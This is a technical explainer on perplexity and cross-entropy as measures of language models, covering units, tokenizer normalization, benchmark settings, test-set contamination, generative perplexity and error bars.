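# Perplexity as a measure of language models, and what small differences in bits mean

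## How perplexity is computed

Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. To test a model, researchers run it on text it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. Perplexity combines those probabilities into a single number. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1, the score of a model that predicted every word with certainty. A speech-recognition group at IBM introduced the measure in 1977. Developers of large language models still use it, though they more often report its logarithm, called the cross-entropy or simply "the loss".

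Two models, or two ways of training the same model, often differ in cross-entropy by only a few hundredths or tenths of a bit. To judge whether such a gap matters, we need to know what the cross-entropy is averaged over and how far it is from the lowest value any model could reach.

### From probabilities to bits

*N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), begins with the unfinished sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A good model gives a high probability to "blue", "green" or "clear" as the next word and almost none to "refrigerator". The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so a model can raise one only by lowering others.

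Current models predict tokens, which are pieces of text, often words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from the model's fixed vocabulary. Any text can be split this way, including words nobody has written before.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. This product is awkward as a score because it shrinks with every token, so longer texts generally score lower, and it soon becomes too small for a computer to store. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which avoids the storage problem, and dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes the effect of length.

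The surprisal of a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$s_i = -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. If a model gives a token probability zero and the token then occurs, its surprisal is infinite, which makes the perplexity of the whole text infinite. Older models worked by counting word sequences, so their builders moved a little probability to sequences that never appeared in the training text.

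Cross-entropy is the average surprisal over the $N$ tokens of a text, and perplexity is 2 raised to that power:

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{H}$$

Suppose the test text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. The total is 8 bits, the average is 2 bits per token, and the perplexity is 2², or 4. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same answer, since their product is 1/256 and the fourth root of 256 is 4.

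If the model raises the probability of only the last token, from 1/4 to 1/2, the surprisals become 1, 2, 3 and 1. The average falls to 1.75 bits per token, and the perplexity falls to about 3.36. Reducing the surprisal of one of the four tokens by one bit lowers the average by a quarter of a bit. Reducing the surprisal of every token by a quarter of a bit would lower the average by the same amount, so the final score can't distinguish the two cases.

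The surprisals have to be averaged in bits before the result is converted to perplexity. The perplexity of a single token is one over its probability, which gives 2, 4, 8 and 4 for the original four tokens. The mean of these values is 4.5, but the perplexity of the text is 4. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026), which examines models token by token, uses single-token perplexities because they are very high for tokens with very low probability, which makes those tokens easy to find. But unlike surprisals, these perplexities do not add up across a text.

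Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million words from the same newspaper. The model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. Using the preceding word as well lowered perplexity to 170, and using the two preceding words lowered it to 109. These perplexities correspond to cross-entropies of about 9.91, 7.41 and 6.77 bits per word, so the first word of context reduced cross-entropy by 2.5 bits per word and the second by about 0.64.

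The test text must be held out, meaning it was not in the training data. If test sentences leak into training, the model gives them artificially high probabilities and the perplexity comes out too low. Repeated testing on the same held-out text has a similar but milder effect, because developers gradually adjust the model to its peculiarities. Jurafsky and Martin therefore recommend using a separate development set for everyday comparisons and running the final test set very few times.

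### Bits, nats and percentages

Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is 1.443 bits. Perplexity is the same either way if the base matches the unit, so a loss in bits is the exponent of 2 and a loss in nats is the exponent of *e*. *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling*, a 2019 explainer in the online AI magazine The Gradient, notes that the common neural network libraries compute the loss in nats because natural logarithms are faster, but urges researchers to publish in bits. Many papers still report a loss without a unit, and most of these losses are in nats.

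Because perplexity is an exponential of cross-entropy, a fixed difference in bits multiplies perplexity by a fixed factor.

| Rise in cross-entropy, per token | The same in nats per token | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bit | 0.0069 | up 0.7% |
| 0.1 bit | 0.069 | up 7.2% |
| 1 bit | 0.693 | doubles |
| 1.443 bits | 1 | multiplied by 2.718 |

A fall of 0.1 bits per token in cross-entropy lowers perplexity by 6.7%, a slightly smaller percentage change than an equal rise produces. For small gaps, the difference in nats is nearly equal to the fractional change in perplexity, so lowering the loss by 0.02 nats per token lowers perplexity by about 2%.

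A given saving in bits per token divides perplexity by the same factor at any starting level, but the number of perplexity points it removes depends on that level. Going from a perplexity of 100 to 95 saves 0.074 bits per token. Going from 20 to 15, also five points, saves 0.415, more than five times as much. Unlike a gain in bits per token, a gain in perplexity points can therefore be interpreted only if the starting perplexity is known.

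### Perplexity as a number of choices

A model that gave every token in a text a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as a model choosing among four equally likely options at each step. People therefore often read perplexity as an equivalent number of equally likely choices. Fred Jelinek and his colleagues at IBM introduced it in 1977 to measure how hard a speech-recognition task was. They showed by counterexample that vocabulary size and branching factor, the number of words the task's grammar allows at each point, are both misleading measures of difficulty, and proposed perplexity as a better measure of "equivalent choice".

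Their table of well-known tasks shows that vocabulary size and branching factor can be misleading measures of difficulty. The CMU-AIX05 task had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and a branching factor of 35, while IBM-Raleigh had 250 words and a branching factor of about 7.3. IBM-Raleigh nevertheless had the higher perplexity, 7.74 per word against 6.41, because many of the words that the CMU grammar allowed were improbable and so added little difficulty.

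Jurafsky and Martin show the same effect with a toy language of three words, "red", "green" and "blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text in that language. A second model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1. Its perplexity on the text "red red red red blue" is 1.89, although all three words remain possible at every step.

This reading is loose, partly because perplexity is an average over positions. At some positions the next token is nearly certain, and at others many tokens are plausible, so a model with a perplexity of 4 doesn't necessarily have four plausible candidates each time. In the four-token example, one token has probability 1/2 and another has 1/8.

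Perplexity can also mislead readers about accuracy. If one of two outcomes has a probability of 0.9, the best guess is right 90% of the time. The perplexity is 1.38, which a reader might wrongly take to mean that the best guess is right one time in 1.38, or 72% of the time.

Perplexity can also exceed the number of options. If the model that favors red is given the text "blue blue blue blue blue", it assigns each token a probability of 0.1, so the perplexity is 10, even though the language has only three words. Perplexity can be interpreted as a number of choices when it measures only the uncertainty within a distribution. When a model's probabilities do not match the text, perplexity also includes a penalty for the mismatch.

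### Perplexity as the length of a compressed file

Interpreting cross-entropy as a compressed length is much more accurate. Arithmetic coding can turn any language model into a file compressor, and the compressed file is almost exactly as long as the text's total surprisal in bits.

The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece for the token that occurred, divides that piece among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on. With the four tokens above, the interval shrinks to a width of 1/2, then 1/8, 1/64 and 1/256. Any number inside the last interval identifies the whole text, and writing one down takes about 8 binary digits, which matches the surprisals' total of 8 bits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the text.

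Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, give the exact length as the total surprisal, rounded up to a whole number, plus one bit, which is 9 bits here. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) gives a general bound in which the expected length is between 0 and 2 bits more than the cross-entropy of the whole sequence. This overhead applies once per sequence, so it is negligible for a text of thousands of tokens. The equivalence between prediction and compression is now routine enough that *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text with language models, treats compression performance as depending almost entirely on how well the model predicts.

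A model that scores 0.1 bit per token lower than another would compress a text of a million tokens into 100,000 fewer bits, or 12,500 fewer bytes.

Compressing text this way requires that the sender and receiver both already have the model. Delétang and colleagues used Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to compress one gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. When they counted the model's parameters as part of the compressed file, the total was about 14 times the size of the original. The compressed length alone measures how well a model predicts and ignores the model's size, which doesn't matter when comparing the predictions of two models.

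### The entropy floor

No model can push the cross-entropy of ordinary text to zero, because text is not fully predictable. The sentence about Walden Pond could really have continued with "blue" or with "clear". Information theory separates this unavoidable part from the part that a better model could remove. Write $p$ for the true probabilities with which text of some kind occurs and $q$ for the model's probabilities. Then

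$$H(p, q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The left side is the cross-entropy. $H(p)$ is the entropy of the text, its average surprisal under the true probabilities. The last term is the KL divergence from the text to the model, the average number of extra bits from predicting with $q$ when the text follows $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

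Jurafsky and Martin illustrate these terms with a horse race borrowed from an older textbook, with horses in place of tokens. Eight horses have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each, so the entropy is 2 bits per race. A bettor who treats all eight as equally likely, and reports each choice with a three-digit binary code, uses 3 bits per race. The cross-entropy is therefore 3 bits per race, and the KL divergence is 1 bit. The bettor's perplexity is 8, and the best possible predictor's is 4.

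The entropy floor is the lowest cross-entropy that any model could reach on a kind of text, or 2 bits per race in the race example. Researchers also call it the irreducible loss, and they call the part of a model's loss above it the reducible loss. A small gain is a larger share of the reducible loss than of the total loss. If a model had a loss of 2 bits per token and the floor were 1.5, a gain of 0.1 bits would remove 5% of the total loss but 20% of the reducible loss.

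Nobody knows $p$ for natural language, but a model's cross-entropy on a long text gives an upper limit on the entropy. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) used this method to put the entropy of English at or below 1.75 bits per character. The upper limit assumes that the statistics of the language stay constant along the text, which Jurafsky and Martin point out is false for real language.

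Another way to estimate the entropy of the data is to measure how the loss falls as models grow, and extrapolate. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted the loss of many models to a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of model size or training compute. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the shrinking term as the KL divergence. The approach worked well for images reduced to 8 by 8 pixels, where the fits against model size and compute gave constants of 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token. For language, they could not obtain a meaningful estimate. Their interpretation also assumes that a model of unlimited size with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly. If the architecture prevents this, the fitted constant includes the remaining KL divergence and overestimates the entropy.

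The floor also depends on how much of the preceding text the model can use, so it is lower for predictions from 10,000 tokens of context than from 100. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, estimated how the entropy of the next token falls as the available context grows, using the losses of trained models as upper bounds. The gap between this entropy and its long-context limit shrank as a power of the context length, with an exponent of about 0.33 on simple machine-written stories and 0.27 on Wikipedia articles. Each doubling of the context therefore removes roughly a fifth of the remaining gap for the stories and a sixth for the articles.

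Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, describes the floor as uncertainty about information missing from the input, which persists even with a perfect model, and gives computer code as an example. A precise specification may completely determine what a program must do, but programmers can still choose different variable names and layouts, so the next token stays uncertain. Some of the bits in any cross-entropy score come from arbitrary choices like these, so the floor also doesn't measure how hard it is to be correct.

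### Why the measure has lasted

Jurafsky and Martin hold that the best way to evaluate a language model is to put it into an application and measure how much the application improves. To test two models for speech recognition this way, you have to run the whole recogniser once with each and compare the transcripts, which takes a lot of computation. Computing perplexity requires only one pass of the model over held-out text. Nobody has to write questions or label answers, because the text already contains the correct next token at each position.

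Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, step by step, to lower the average surprisal of the training text. Delétang and colleagues observe that this is the same objective as compressing that text as far as possible. The average surprisal of held-out text therefore shows directly whether training is working, and it responds smoothly to changes in the model that are too small to alter any of its answers. Jurafsky and Martin caution that a lower perplexity usually goes along with better results on real tasks but does not guarantee them, and they advise confirming a gain with an end-to-end test where possible.

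## When two scores can be compared

Two perplexities are directly comparable only if both models split the same text into the same tokens. Developers usually build their own tokenizers, and a model whose tokenizer splits text into more pieces gets a lower perplexity even if its predictions are equally good. The amount of context, the choice of tokens to score and any overlap between test text and training data also change the score, sometimes by more than the difference between the two models.

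### Different tokenizers

Suppose models A and B both give a short passage a total surprisal of 8 bits. A's tokenizer cuts the passage into two tokens, so A's cross-entropy is 4 bits per token and its perplexity is 16. B's tokenizer cuts it into four tokens, so B's cross-entropy is 2 bits per token and its perplexity is 4. B's perplexity is lower, but the two models predict the passage equally well and would compress it to the same length.

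To make the scores comparable, divide both totals by the same number. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the two token counts and $P_B$ the perplexity of model B. B's total surprisal is $n_B \log_2 P_B$ bits. Dividing it by A's token count and raising 2 to the result gives B's perplexity on A's tokens:

$$P_B' = 2^{\,(n_B \log_2 P_B)/n_A} = P_B^{\,n_B/n_A}$$

Raising a perplexity to the power of the first tokenizer's token count divided by the second's converts it from the first tokenizer to the second. In the example, 4 to the power 4/2 is 16, which matches A's perplexity.

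Bytes are a more neutral unit because they belong to the text and not to any model. A byte is eight binary digits, enough to store one unaccented letter or a space. If a text has $n$ tokens and $B$ bytes, and a model's cross-entropy on it is $H$ bits per token, then

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{nH}{B}$$

If the passage in the example is 16 bytes long, both models score 0.5 bits per byte. A loss in nats has to be multiplied by 1.443 to convert it to bits.

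### The WikiText-2 benchmark

Taylor and McCoy applied the token-count rule to 18 open models in their Weighted Perplexity Benchmark. They scored each model on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles that developers often use to test open models, and adjusted every perplexity to the token count of Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer, which split the text into 288,768 tokens. Google's Gemma tokenizer produced 2.1% more tokens, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5% more, DeepSeek's 5.7% more, and the tokenizer for Mistral's Mixtral models 13.8% more.

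| Model | Tokens | Raw perplexity | Perplexity on Llama 3's tokens | Bits per Llama 3 token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 288,768 | 2.824 | 2.824 | 1.50 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 328,704 | 2.973 | 3.457 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V2 | 305,152 | 3.980 | 4.304 | 2.11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.740 | 4.899 | 2.29 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.104 | 4.989 | 2.32 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 294,912 | 5.776 | 5.996 | 2.58 |
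| Llama 3.1 8B | 288,768 | 6.404 | 6.404 | 2.68 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 299,008 | 6.256 | 6.676 | 2.74 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 299,008 | 7.224 | 7.749 | 2.95 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 294,912 | 7.438 | 7.762 | 2.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 288,768 | 8.082 | 8.082 | 3.01 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 299,008 | 8.151 | 8.780 | 3.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 288,252 | 8.840 | 8.805 | 3.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 299,008 | 8.424 | 9.085 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 288,768 | 10.195 | 10.195 | 3.35 |
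| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 299,008 | 9.802 | 10.628 | 3.41 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 294,912 | 10.801 | 11.362 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 299,008 | 13.908 | 15.269 | 3.93 |

Mixtral 8x7B has a raw perplexity of 4.104 and Gemma 3 27B has 4.740, so Mixtral seems to lead by 0.21 bits per token. But Mixtral's total surprisal is spread over 11% more tokens. Per Llama 3 token, Mixtral's perplexity is 4.104^(328,704/288,768) = 4.989 and Gemma's is 4.740^(294,912/288,768) = 4.899, so Gemma leads by 0.026 bits. The same conversion swaps three other pairs of neighbors in the ranking: Llama 3.1 8B overtakes Qwen 3 30B-A3B, Llama 4 Scout overtakes Qwen 2.5 3B, and Llama 3.2 1B overtakes Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

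Taylor and McCoy also fitted a line to the 13 models that use all their parameters for every token, with the parameter count $N$ in billions:

$$\ln P' \approx 2.48 - 0.296 \ln N$$

The fit explains 94% of the variance in the logarithm of perplexity. Doubling the parameter count lowers perplexity by about 18.5%, which saves 0.296 bits per Llama 3 token. On this fit, Mixtral's raw lead of 0.21 bits would correspond to about 60% more parameters, and Gemma's restated lead of 0.026 bits to about 6% more. The fit uses only a few models and one text, and Taylor and McCoy caution against relying on it too much.

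Restating a score assumes that the total surprisal reflects all the probability the model gives the text, which is not quite true. A model could produce the word "beautifully" as one token or as "beautiful" followed by "ly", and it gives some probability to both. The standard score counts only the tokenizer's split, so it slightly understates the probability of the text. Taylor and McCoy mention the stricter method of summing over all possible splits, which takes much more computation.

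### Gaps per byte and gaps per token

English text averages about four bytes per token with current tokenizers, so a gap between two models is about four times larger in bits per token than in bits per byte. A lead of 0.05 bits per byte is about 0.2 bits per token, which lowers perplexity per token by 13%. If the 0.05 were per token, the fall would be only 3.4%. Gemma's restated lead over Mixtral of 0.026 bits per token is less than 0.007 bits per byte.

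Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* describes a tool that compares any two models in bits per byte. Marin is an open project that trains language models, and its developers use the tool to find kinds of text on which their own model does worse than another. Both models receive the same documents, and each uses its own tokenizer. The tool then assigns each token's surprisal to the bytes that the token covers. If one tokenizer keeps "beautifully" whole and another splits it in two, the single token's surprisal and the two pieces' combined surprisal are both assigned to the same 11 bytes. The tool can then compare the models on one document or a whole collection.

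The gap is model A's bits per byte minus model B's. Marin's developers enter their own model as A, so a positive gap means Marin has the higher loss. By default the tool scores at most 256 documents from each dataset and 32 kilobytes of each document. It can also score only part of a text. For example, it can give the model a question as context and count only the bytes of the answer toward the average.

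### Context, windows and scored tokens

A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so evaluators cut a long test text into windows. The simplest method treats the windows as separate texts, so the model predicts the first tokens of each window with almost no context, which raises the average surprisal. The alternative is to let the windows overlap and score only the tokens that the previous window did not cover.

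Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* measures how the choice of windows affects the perplexity of GPT-2 Large, which can take in 1,024 tokens. With separate windows, the model scores 19.44 on WikiText-2. If the windows start 512 tokens apart, so that nearly every scored token has at least 512 tokens before it, the model scores 16.44. The difference is 0.24 bits per token, more than Mixtral's raw lead over Gemma.

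Longer windows also lower the score. A compressed copy of Meta's first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has a perplexity of about 5.91 with windows of 512 tokens, 5.44 with 1,024 and 5.29 with 2,048. The first doubling lowers the loss by 0.12 bits per token and the second by 0.04.

Window length usually matters little when the models differ only in how they were compressed. *RSQ* (2025), a paper on storing model parameters with fewer bits, notes that earlier papers used windows of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Its own tests at 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens gave lower perplexities for longer windows but similar gaps between compression methods. Window length matters more when the models were trained with different context lengths. In the *SkyLadder* (2025) experiments, models trained with short contexts had lower perplexity on short test sequences than models trained with long contexts. A short-window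 test can therefore favor a model that would do worse on long documents.

Programs also differ in which tokens they count. Taylor and McCoy used llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. According to a copy of its source code on the code-indexing site Rust Digger, it cuts the text into separate windows and scores only the last half of each, so that every scored token has some context. In a window of 512 tokens, it scores the last 256.

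All but one of Taylor and McCoy's token counts are exact multiples of 512, which suggests that the program used windows of that length and dropped the incomplete one at the end. The dropped text is at most 0.2% of the total, too little to change the order of Gemma and Mixtral. A larger problem is that 512 of Mixtral's tokens cover about 10% less text than 512 of Gemma's, so Mixtral had less context for each prediction. Restating perplexity on a common token count doesn't correct for this. If Mixtral gains from context at the rate LLaMA did between 512 and 1,024 tokens, the difference would add roughly 0.02 bits per token to its score, which is most of Gemma's restated lead of 0.026. The two models are about level on this text, even before allowing for statistical noise.

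The llama.cpp documentation page *Perplexity* warns that its numbers are not directly comparable with those of other projects. It gives uncompressed Llama 3 8B a perplexity of 6.23 on WikiText-2, while *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), a survey of compression methods, lists 5.75. That is a difference of 0.12 bits per token for the same model on the same text.

*Post-Training Probability Manifold Correction via Structured SVD Pruning and Self-Referential Distillation* (2026) shows a much larger discrepancy. It gives Qwen3-0.6B a perplexity of 35.87 on WikiText-2 and acknowledges that other evaluations report about 11 to 15. The difference is at least 1.26 bits per token. The paper attributes it to the evaluation method, including overlapping windows and a large vocabulary, but these don't account for the gap. Overlapping windows normally lower perplexity, and Taylor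 and McCoy found that Qwen's tokenizer produces only 3.5% more tokens than Llama 3's. The figure is therefore of little use outside that paper.

### Joining documents and averaging

WikiText-2 comes as rows of text, and evaluators decide how to join them. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) joins the entries with two line breaks and adds no special tokens for the start or end of a text. *Spectral-MoE* (2026) keeps empty rows and special tokens. Both cut the joined text into separate blocks, 4,096 tokens long in the first paper and 2,048 in the second, and drop any incomplete block at the end. *zip2zip++* (2026) treats the test set as 62 documents, allows 1,024 tokens of context, and reports perplexity per byte.

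If an evaluator joins documents, the model has to predict the opening of one article from the end of an unrelated one. The effect on the score depends on how often this happens. With 62 documents in nearly 290,000 tokens, even 10 extra bits at every boundary would add only 0.002 bits per token. In a collection of 500-token web pages, the same 10 bits would add 0.02.

Some collections are too large to score in full, so the choice of documents becomes another setting. *zip2zip++* uses a fixed sample of 1,000 documents from each large collection. For four versions of one model, the scores on the sample differed from those on the full collection by up to 0.04 in perplexity per byte, but the order of the versions never changed. A good model has a perplexity per byte below 2 on English. At that level, a difference of 0.04 is about 0.03 bits per byte or more, which is over 0.1 bits per token.

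Sampling may also explain why published scores for the same model disagree more on C4, a very large collection of web pages, than on WikiText-2. For the uncompressed Llama 3 70B, the survey of compression methods reports a perplexity of 6.85 on C4, and *MARR* (2026), another compression paper, reports 7.17, a difference of 0.07 bits per token. On WikiText-2 they report 2.9 and 2.85.

Evaluators can also make the mistake of converting losses to perplexity before averaging them, with whole texts as well as single tokens. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) computes a perplexity for each sequence and reports the mean. For texts of equal length, the mean of the perplexities is never lower than the perplexity of the mean loss, and the gap grows as the texts vary more in difficulty.

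### Test text in the training data

A test text is no longer held out if the training data contains a copy of it. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how such copies affect the loss. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions. They then measured each model's cross-entropy on the correct solutions.

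For each number of copies, they fitted the loss to a constant plus a term that shrinks as training compute grows, the same form that Henighan and colleagues used to estimate an entropy floor. The constant was 3.594, presumably in nats per token, with no copies in the training data, and 0.035 with 316 copies. Almost every model trained with a single copy scored below 3.594. If the fitted curve holds at any scale, a model trained on clean data could not score that low, however much compute was used.

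That single copy made up about 0.2% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.02% of the largest's. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, and for heavily contaminated models, training on more fresh text raised the test loss again. The low loss reflected memorised wording, since the contaminated models solved no more problems than the clean ones when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers. The extrapolation starts from very small models, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size in a large model, where one copy would be a much smaller share of the training data.

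Developers commonly train on Wikipedia, so memorisation is a serious possibility for WikiText-2. In Taylor and McCoy's table, the largest drop in perplexity within one family is from Llama 3.1 8B, at 6.404, to Llama 3.1 70B, at 2.824. This is a drop of 1.18 bits per token, while their fitted line predicts 0.93 for that increase in size. The Llama models improve by about 0.22 bits per doubling of parameters between 1B and 8B, and by 0.38 between 8B and 70B. One possible explanation is that the 70B model has memorised part of the test text.

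If memorisation explains part of the gain from size, the gain should be smaller on text that the model is less likely to have memorised. The compression survey's figures fit this prediction. From Llama 3 8B to 70B, the loss falls by 0.99 bits per token on WikiText-2 but only 0.43 on C4. But Llama 2 shows a similar pattern, with gains of 0.72 on WikiText-2 and 0.34 on C4 between 7B and 70B. Either memorisation of Wikipedia is common in large Llama models, or size helps more on encyclopedia articles than on web pages for some other reason, such as better recall of facts.

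A comparison of Llama 2 70B with Llama 3 70B gives some further support. *MARR* lists perplexities of 3.32 for Llama 2 and 2.85 for Llama 3 on WikiText-2, and 5.71 and 7.17 on C4. Llama 2's vocabulary is only about a quarter as large, so its tokens are shorter, which makes Llama 3 look worse by comparison. If Llama 2's tokenizer cuts both texts about as finely as Mixtral's cuts WikiText-2, Llama 2's scores restated for Llama 3's tokens are roughly 3.92 and 7.27. Llama 3 then leads by 0.46 bits per token on Wikipedia text and by only 0.02 on web text.

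Llama 3.1 70B can memorise long passages. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book* describes a study in which the model memorised more of most books than any other model tested, although only a few popular books showed significant memorisation. This does not show that it memorised WikiText-2. A better test would be to score the 8B and 70B models on encyclopedia articles written after their training data ended. If the gap stayed at about 1.2 bits per token, memorisation could not be the main cause. Marin's documentation similarly advises treating a surprising result on code or web text as a hypothesis and checking where the text came from.

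### Text that a model generated

Generative perplexity, which is common in research on diffusion language models, is a different measurement from the perplexity of held-out text. Researchers have the model generate text and measure the perplexity of that text under a second model, usually GPT-2 Large. They do this because the exact probability that a diffusion model gives a text is usually impractical to compute. These models start from noise or blanks and revise many positions at once over a series of steps, so the same text can arise in an enormous number of ways.

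Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show why a low score need not indicate good text. Let $P$ be the distribution of real text, $M$ an ordinary language model under test, $G$ the distribution of text from a generator, $R$ the scoring model, and $L$ the length of each text in tokens. Then

$$\log_2 \text{perplexity} = \frac{1}{L}\left[H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M)\right]$$

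$$\log_2 \text{generative perplexity} = \frac{1}{L}\left[H(G) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, R)\right]$$

In the first equation, $H(P)$ is the entropy of the test text and is the same for every model, so a lower score always means a smaller KL divergence. In the second, $H(G)$ is the entropy of the generator, which can differ from one generator to another. A generator can lower its score by moving closer to the scoring model or by producing less varied text, and the score alone doesn't show which. A generator gets the lowest possible score by always writing the single text to which the scoring model gives the highest probability.

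In the toy language of "red", "green" and "blue", suppose the scoring model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1. A generator that copies these probabilities exactly has a cross-entropy of 0.92 bits per word and a generative perplexity of 1.89. A generator that writes only "red" has a cross-entropy of 0.32 bits per word and a generative perplexity of 1.25. The second generator gets the better, lower score although it has lost all the variety of the language.

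To catch this, researchers usually also report token entropy, which measures how varied the tokens are within each generated text. It catches a generator that repeats one word, but not one that produces the same varied text every time. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that for any two scores that are averages of grades given to individual texts, some generator with at most two different outputs achieves the best possible trade-off between them. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) points out that small changes in token entropy can also reorder the models.

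Several experiments in 2026 exploited these weaknesses, all with GPT-2 Large as the scoring model. In *Open CDLM* (2026), 512 real web texts of 128 tokens each had a generative perplexity of 25.96. Replacing all of them with copies of one easily predicted text lowered it to 2.46, while token entropy rose slightly. Doubling the spaces in the real texts lowered it to 14.31, probably because the extra spaces are easy to predict and bring down the average. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) replaced a growing share of 3,000 texts with copies of one text. Generative perplexity fell from 14.1 to 8.9, while token entropy stayed almost constant. In the same paper, GPT-2 Large gave its own text a lower perplexity (7.5) than text from the larger and stronger GPT-2 XL (8.5).

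Franca and Tong built four generators that require no training. One cycles through the 400 most common tokens of the OpenWebText collection in order of frequency, beginning with a comma, "the" and a period. Its generative perplexity is 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real text and better than that of all but one of the 12 trained models they tested. After the first pass through the list, the scoring model can predict the rest by copying. The generator's token entropy is higher than that of real text. A similar cycle of 64 tokens scored 29.4 on LM1B, a collection of news sentences, where real text scored 56.9 and the best trained model 72.1.

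Measures that compare the whole set of generated texts with a set of real ones do detect these tricks. One of them, MAUVE, is near 1 when the two sets are alike, and it was 0.004 for both cycles. Franca and Tong recommend using several such measures along with pairwise judgments by a language model, because different measures ranked the trained models differently.

### What a published score must state

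The description of the method in *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* takes only a few sentences and covers most of what another researcher needs to reproduce the number. A complete statement gives:

- the name, version and split of the test text, and the exact documents if the evaluators scored only a sample;
- the unit, as bits or nats per token, byte, character or word;
- the tokenizer, the number of tokens it produced and the length of the text in bytes, so that a reader can restate the score;
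- the window length, any overlap between windows, and the treatment of the last incomplete window;
- the tokens that count toward the average, including whether the first token of a window and any special tokens do;
- the way the evaluators joined or separated documents, including blank lines;
- the order of averaging, which should be the mean loss over all scored tokens first and the exponential afterwards;
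- the precision at which they stored the model's parameters, since heavy compression raises perplexity;
- the date at which the training data ended, and any search for copies of the test text in it;
- for generated text, the scoring model, the number and length of the samples, the settings used to generate them, the score of real text under the same scoring model, and a measure of variety across samples.

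## Telling a real difference from noise

Two models scored under identical settings can get different losses by chance. The test text is a finite sample, and another sample of the same kind of text would give slightly different losses. Training is partly random, so a developer who runs the same recipe twice gets two models with different losses. The evaluator also chose one kind of text, and the two models might compare differently on another. A longer test text reduces only the uncertainty from the finite sample.

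### Error bars when tokens are not independent

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of how many there are. About 95% of the time, the average lies within two standard errors of the value that an unlimited sample would give. The formula assumes that the values are independent, but the values for tokens in the same document are not. For example, a chemistry article full of rare compound names is hard to predict throughout, while a standard legal notice is easy throughout. A thousand tokens from one document therefore give a much less precise estimate of the average than a thousand tokens from a thousand documents.

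Suppose a test text has 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and token surprisals have a standard deviation of 3 bits. If all 500,000 tokens were independent, the standard error of the mean would be 3/√500,000, or about 0.004 bits per token. If the documents' average losses have a standard deviation of 0.6 bits per token, using documents as the unit gives a standard error of 0.6/√500, or about 0.027 bits per token, about six times larger.

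Benchmarks have the same problem when several questions concern one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for such groups, and it carries over to documents. Let $S_d$ be the total surprisal of document $d$, $n_d$ its length in tokens, $n$ the length of the whole text and $H$ the overall cross-entropy. Then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_d \left(S_d - n_d H\right)^2}$$

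Each term in the sum is how many more or fewer bits a document took than average text of its length. For documents of equal length, the formula reduces to the spread between documents divided by the square root of the number of documents. Measuring length in bytes gives the standard error in bits per byte.

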